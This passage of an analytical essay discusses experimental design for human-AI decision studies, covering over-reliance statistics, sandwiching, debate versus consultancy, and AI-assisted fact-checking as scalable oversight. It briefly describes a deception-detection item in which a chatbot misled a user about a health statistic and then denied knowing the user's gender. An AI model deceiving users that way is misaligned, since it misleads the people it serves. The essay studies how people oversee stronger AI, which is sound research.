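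The framework also restricts participants to two options, their own answer or the model's, so it doesn't cover numerical compromises or people who reconsider and find a third answer. Researchers also can't tell from discrimination loss whether people misjudged the model or themselves. Guo and colleagues expect that a remedy for either loss would usually affect the other too.

### Eight errors are a small sample

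If a model scores 84% on 50 items, it makes eight errors. With 100 participants, that gives 800 trials with wrong advice, but they all involve the same eight errors. If two of those errors are obvious, over-reliance will look low, and recruiting more people won't change that.

Suppose the share of people who accept wrong advice varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, and individual acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. With eight errors and 100 people, the standard errors from these two sources are 7.1 points (20/√8) and 2.5 points (25/√100), which combine to 7.5 points. Doubling the number of participants reduces the combined standard error to 7.3 points, while doubling the number of errors reduces it to 5.6.

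Comparing two displays on the same items is more precise, because an obvious error is obvious in both groups. What remains is variation in the display's effect from one error to another. An experimenter can account for both sources with a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats the people and the items as samples from larger populations:

log-odds of following = constant + a × display + b × advice right + k × (display × advice right) + person + item

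The coefficient k measures whether the display changes discrimination. The experimenter should also let the display's effect vary between items, or the analysis will treat repeated reactions to one mistake as independent evidence. Guo and colleagues' published procedure has the same weakness because it resamples individual trials to estimate uncertainty.

Distributing a large pool of items among participants increases the number of errors without increasing anyone's workload. Berger and colleagues list the people and cases in the data they reanalysed, from which it is easy to estimate the number of distinct errors:

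| Task | People | Cases | Model's accuracy | Distinct model errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer reviews | 92 | 50 | 84% | 8 |
| Deepfake videos | 304 | 54 | 78% | about 12 |
| Hotel reviews | 80 | 319 | 87% | about 41 |
| Re-arrest | 271 | 1,983 | 67% | about 654 |

Lai and Tan's study had the fewest participants in this table but five times as many errors as the beer-review task, because they did not all see the same reviews. Srinivasan and Thomason did this on a smaller scale, randomly assigning each participant to one of ten sequences of 30 problems.

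*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* instead used 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model. This gives plenty of trials for measuring RAIR and RSR and makes the models appear equally accurate. But it also makes them appear right only half the time, although their accuracy on test data was 82% and 73%, so selecting items distorts their apparent accuracy more than usual.

A real model is always right on some questions and always wrong on others, so comparing people's reactions to right and wrong advice also means comparing different questions. An experimenter who creates the advice can avoid this by giving some participants the right answer to a question and others the wrong one.

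RSR is especially unstable for individuals. If someone is correct without help on four of the eight trials where the AI is wrong, their RSR is based on only those four trials, and one decision changes it by 25 percentage points. Averaging individual scores gives a participant with one relevant trial as much weight as a participant with eight, and it leaves out anyone with none because they have no score. Fitting the statistical model to all trials avoids both problems.

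### First answers or a separate control group

A participant's first answer can serve as her baseline, but the model's advice on earlier cases may already have influenced it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants who used the dengue-heavy model chose dengue more and more often before seeing its advice. Their first answers already reflected some of the model's bias, so counting only switches from those answers would understate its total influence.

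Committing to an answer before seeing advice also changes how people use it, as with the veterinary radiologists. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their switch rate closer to the ideal without helping them choose the right cases in which to switch.

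An unassisted control group avoids both effects, but leaves individual switches unobserved. The experimenter can still estimate average RAIR and RSR by comparing the two groups separately on items the model got right and wrong:

RAIR = (assisted − unassisted accuracy) / (1 − unassisted accuracy), on items with right advice

1 − RSR = (unassisted − assisted accuracy) / unassisted accuracy, on items with wrong advice

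If accuracy rises from 60% to 84% on items with right advice, people corrected 24/40, or 60%, of their wrong answers, which is the RAIR. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on items with wrong advice, people abandoned 20% of their right answers. Both calculations assume that people change their answers only to match the advice, but some of the orthopaedists changed answers that the AI had agreed with.

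Comparing separate groups also hides who improved. Baek and colleagues point out that a team average can beat both baselines without any individual doing so. Suppose a model scores 70%, half the people score 60% alone and half score 80%. If the weaker half always follow the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average is 75%, compared with 70% for the model and for people alone, but no one beats both the model and their own unaided score.

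Baek and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of people who score higher with AI assistance than either they or the AI would alone. Each person who worked alone gets a benchmark score, which is the higher of her own score and the AI's. For each cut-off, the share of assisted scores at or below it is subtracted from the share of benchmark scores at or below it. The bound is the largest of these differences. In their inventory experiment, it was between 30% and 60%, depending on the scenario.

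The proof is sound, but the estimates are probably too high. Each scenario had only about 23 people per group, and choosing the largest gap also picks up chance differences. With groups that small, the estimate could average as much as 18% even if assistance had no effect. Because the estimate can never be negative, published intervals that exclude zero are weak evidence of an effect.

The best design uses three groups: one that gets no advice, one that answers before seeing the advice, and one that sees the advice immediately. Comparing the second group's initial answers with the unassisted group's answers shows whether working with the model has changed how people answer on their own. Comparing the two assisted groups shows the effect of answering before seeing the advice.

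### Testing for complementary performance

To test for complementary performance, the experimenter should compare the human-AI team with unassisted people and with the model alone, using a one-sided test at the 5% level for each, and claim success only if the team does significantly better in both. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim would require a significant result in a comparison where the team has no real lead, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

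Suppose 100 people judge 50 items with advice from a model that scores 84% on them. They are right on 95% of the items the model gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, so they average 87.8%. A separate group of 100 averages 82% without advice. The advised group therefore leads the unassisted group by 5.8 points and the model by 3.8. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard errors of these leads are 1.3 and 0.9. Both leads are clearly statistically significant, as long as the claim concerns only these 50 items.

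A claim about similar items in general must also account for the uncertainty from sampling items. The assisted group is 5 points behind the model on each of the 42 items the model gets right and 50 points ahead on each of the eight it gets wrong. These differences have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so sampling 50 items adds a standard error of 20/√50, or 2.9 points, and the 3.8-point lead over the model is no longer significant. It would be significant with 200 items in the same proportions, even if each person still judged only 50. If the experimenter fixes the mix at 42 and eight and limits the claim to sets with that mix, the uncertainty is smaller, but it still depends on how much people's accuracy varies among items of the same kind.

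Researchers can resample people and items together thousands of times, recalculate both leads each time, and require each lead to be positive in at least 95% of the samples. Baek and colleagues resampled only people. Their teams beat the better of the two baselines by 0.050 on the profit scale, with a p-value of 0.0001. But the experiment had only three scenarios, which the test treated as fixed. When they compared assisted scores with the higher of each person's solo score and the AI's, the average gain was clearly positive in one scenario, at 0.048, and indistinguishable from zero in the other two. The p-value is strong evidence about those three scenarios together, but gives little indication of how often people would improve on the AI in new ones.

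## Experiments in which the model outperforms its human judges

An experimenter who studies loan decisions can pick a weaker model or harder cases until people and the model are about equally accurate. Researchers in *scalable oversight* have less freedom because they study how people can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at the task. Closing the accuracy gap would remove the situation they want to study. But when the gap is large, people can again improve their accuracy by simply accepting the model's answers.

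Researchers can still check whether assisted people beat the model, which people who always defer to it can't do. They can also check how often assisted people are right on the items the model gets wrong, since people who always defer would get all of these wrong. Both checks need correct answers from a source more reliable than the judges or the model.

### Two early designs

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a design for tasks on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the outcome at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version, with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a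 language model however they liked. Some worked on specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

| Task | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with model | Experts (estimates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| Timed reading | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

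The participants beat the model by about ten points on both tasks, so they weren't just copying it. They described asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story.

The figures come from only four people per task, each answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group, who scored 84% alone in one group and 89% in the other, because the design requires judges weaker than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. Even so, when the group's combined vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

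*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) created the gap by withholding information from the judges. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story she hadn't read. Two debaters who had the full text argued for opposite answers and could show her short quotations from it. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, she heard from one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

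This reverses the knowledge advantage of the income and house-price experiments, in which participants had information the model lacked. Here, the advisers know the whole story and the judge sees only what they show her. General knowledge hardly helps with fiction, and in 91% of debates judges started within five points of 50:50. Default deference doesn't help either, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing.

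The evidence about AI is indirect because the main debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for a future AI that argues well. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced them, debate did no better than consultancy. The debates also started months before the consultancies, so judges probably had more practice when they judged the consultancies. If practice had any effect, it should have favoured consultancy.

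### Fact-checking with a stronger AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied the practical oversight task of deciding whether a sentence written by a chatbot is accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's Gemini had given real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The participants were online workers who lacked that training but could search the web.

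The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained further for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

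The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual participants on 75.1%. A majority vote of several participants narrowed the gap but didn't close it. However, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and on sentences where its confidence was low, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's.

Jain and colleagues therefore let confidence decide whose answer to use. If the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, they used the participants' majority vote, and otherwise they used the AI's verdict. This rule gave people 280 sentences, on which they were 71.3% accurate and the AI 60.5%. The improvement over the AI alone was

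280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

which raised accuracy to 89.3%. The combination beat both sources even though the AI was much better overall, and no participant had to judge any advice. The gain was statistically significant (p = .012). It would probably be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off for its good results on these ones.

The rule also limits which errors people can catch. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people rated. The AI was confident in the other 125, so people never saw them. Selecting sentences by confidence is a sensible way to use limited human time, but it leaves confident errors unchecked.

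### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for the AI. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. One group saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate.

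Default deference is less likely to distort this comparison than one on the full set. People were already more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so copying its verdicts would have lowered their scores.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
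| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's verdicts and reasoning made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. By the formulas for separate control groups, these people corrected 51% of their wrong answers where the AI was right, but lost 27% of their right answers where it was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations corrected 28% and lost none.

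Quotations let people reason from the evidence without giving them an answer to copy. Jain and colleagues point out that quotations can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Showing two opposing outputs also avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%, perhaps because participants ignored such a long display.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts can mislead. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of .023, and it was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unassisted group. A standard correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about .006. The loss of accuracy when people saw the AI's reasoning with a wrong verdict was much clearer (p < .001). Participants still over-relied on the verdicts in a further test where they could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy.

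### When practice replaced assistance

A follow-up collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using it raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But many of these people may have done the task before, while the 89.3% came from the first round of unassisted participants.

In a later round, unassisted people averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Choosing by confidence still worked: combined accuracy was 90.3% using unassisted people and 90.5% using people who saw the quotations.

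The later figures also cast doubt on whether the quotations produced the earlier rise to 91.3%. On the 280 sentences, individuals with quotations scored 75.1% in the follow-up, and practised individuals without them scored 74.1% in the later round. Practice alone could therefore explain most of the improvement from the original 67.3%, and Jain and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the high scores. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could recruit beginners and practised raters at the same time and randomly give half of each group the quotations.

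It is unclear why assistance stopped helping. Practised raters may have learned to find the sources that the AI would have given them, and some had used the assistant in earlier rounds. More generally, a human baseline can go out of date within one project. Here, people gained 7.6 points between rounds, well over half of their original gap with the AI.

### Harder tasks from AI safety

This approach suited fact-checking because the AI's confidence helped indicate whether its answer was right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,886 items that also covered long documents and deception. The AI alone was 68.9% accurate, and choosing by confidence added only 0.4 points. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those items because it was about as high for wrong answers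 as for right ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger study, which used 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In total, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements. For each item and form of assistance, the most common answer among three people became the committee's answer.

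Unassisted committees scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk), so perfect selection between their answers would score 78.0%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Even so, pairing a model with people would add more than pairing it with a second model. On the items reserved for testing, perfect selection would score 78% to 79% between either model and people, compared with 74.9% between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

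The researchers then gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. They shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage people from just taking the answer it was most confident in. Committee accuracy barely changed overall, at 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on items that it got right.

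Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the opportunity with assistance was only

0.347 × 20.6% = 7.1%

and the ceiling fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. An experimenter who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the loss of almost half of the useful human corrections.

A second form of assistance had a similar result. Gemini divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Committee accuracy rose to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

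In one deception item, a chatbot gave a user a health statistic that applied only if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The dataset's label was "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's candidate answers included both verdicts, with an argument for each, and two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive". Across the deception set, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

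Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational and don't claim that assistance caused the changes. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of random assignment. For the robot tasks, 11 people worked unassisted, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions, so a few unusually good or bad raters could change the results substantially.

The assistants also couldn't search the web, whereas the models answering alone could search on two factual datasets. Missing search results probably explain some of the fall with Sonnet's candidates, but not all of it. The published accuracies suggest that unassisted committees corrected at most about 160 of Sonnet's errors on those two datasets, and assisted committees made about 220 fewer corrections overall. The pattern matches the fact-checking study, where people who saw the AI's verdicts did worse when those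 verdicts were wrong. I treat the loss of corrections as likely but its size as uncertain.

Choosing between the collected answers didn't achieve much of the possible gain in accuracy either. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and type of assistance, even the best-performing selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source.

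### How screening limits the conclusions

These results depend on which tasks the study included. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 candidate benchmarks and tested a screening model on 100 to 200 items from each one that looked suitable. They kept only benchmarks on which the model scored below 70% and at least 90% of the answer labels were correct. High model accuracy was the most common reason for rejection. On one rejected dataset, about spotting backdoors in code, the model scored 95.8%, so human help could have added at most 4.2 points.

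Selecting whole datasets distorts the results less than selecting individual items by whether the model failed them, as Bansal and colleagues did with reviews, because right and wrong answers within each dataset keep roughly their usual proportions. But the screening still affects the averages. The researchers removed tasks that were easy for the model, so the fact that people and Sonnet scored within three points of each other is weak evidence of how they compare on oversight tasks in general. The 12.7% opportunity likewise applies to tasks on which models still make many mistakes.

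Wrong labels are a problem here too, because they make a dataset more likely to pass the screen. The researchers allowed up to 10% of labels to be wrong. At that rate, if every question had two options, around a fifth of Sonnet's apparent errors would be mistakes in the labels. Some labels are also matters of taste. In a dataset about which of two chatbot replies is better, the "right" answer is the one preferred by the person in the original conversation, and raters saw only part of that conversation.

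### How quickly the items go out of date

The 70% limit applied to the screening model, and the models in the main study already exceeded it on several datasets. Sonnet scored above 70% on the test items from four of the eight datasets, including 81% on factual questions it could research online and 84.5% on questions about bias. Neither Sonnet nor Gemini 3 Flash was its developer's strongest model, so a study with the strongest models would probably have had fewer model errors to work with.

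Bowman and colleagues could use general exam questions in 2022 because their best model scored 65.6%, which was between non-experts and experts. Current language models score about as well on those questions as the experts were expected to, so they no longer fall between the two groups. The fact-checking study used chatbot answers from late 2023 and early 2024, and newer models now outperform its AI checker.

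Part of such a dataset remains useful after the model is replaced, however, because unassisted people's answers don't depend on any AI. Researchers can run a new model on the same items and recalculate opportunity, risk and the ceiling without recruiting anyone. If a future model scored 90% on the 3,957 items, for example, the opportunity could be at most 10%, and researchers could calculate its actual value from the stored answers. Only the assisted conditions would need new participants. Outside researchers can't do this with the October study because its researchers haven't made the human ratings public, which they say is to protect raters' anonymity. Sharing ratings with the identifiers removed would keep future datasets useful for longer.

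### Where people can contribute, and where oversight will be needed

Experimenters have good reason to screen for tasks that are hard for models, because a study needs many different model errors to show whether a display helps people catch them. If people are sometimes right when the model is wrong, researchers can also measure whether people still give those right answers with assistance.

Oversight matters most on tasks where people can't easily tell that a capable model is wrong, and screening tends to exclude those tasks. A display that helps people catch a mid-range model's mistakes about household robots may not help them find a flaw in a long proof. Shi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish how people and superhuman systems would complement each other.

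Failures on screened tasks are probably more informative about future oversight than successes. If people give up right answers on questions they could have answered alone, the same display is unlikely to make them more independent on questions they know less about. A success may depend on knowledge that people won't have on harder tasks. This argument has limits, because a stronger assistant might supply better evidence than Sonnet did, and people might be more willing to seek help when they know they need it.

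Researchers can study harder oversight by weakening the judge rather than waiting for a model to fail. They can limit the judge's time or hide a text, which creates a gap between judge and model on questions that experts with full access can still answer, and they can tighten the limit as models improve. If the adviser must argue for a wrong answer half of the time, as in consultancy, the experiment produces plenty of errors and the judge gains nothing by always deferring. However, these assigned errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's natural ones, and a judge who lacks only time or a document may behave differently from one who couldn't understand the answer at all.

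An experimenter who can afford two studies should use the first to find forms of assistance that preserve human corrections on screened tasks, and the second to test the best ones on judges with much less information than the model. Both studies need trustworthy answers, which Jain and colleagues note will become harder to collect once models match the experts who supply them. Researchers would then need tasks whose answers they can verify in other ways, such as code that must pass a thorough set of tests or documents in which they have planted the errors.
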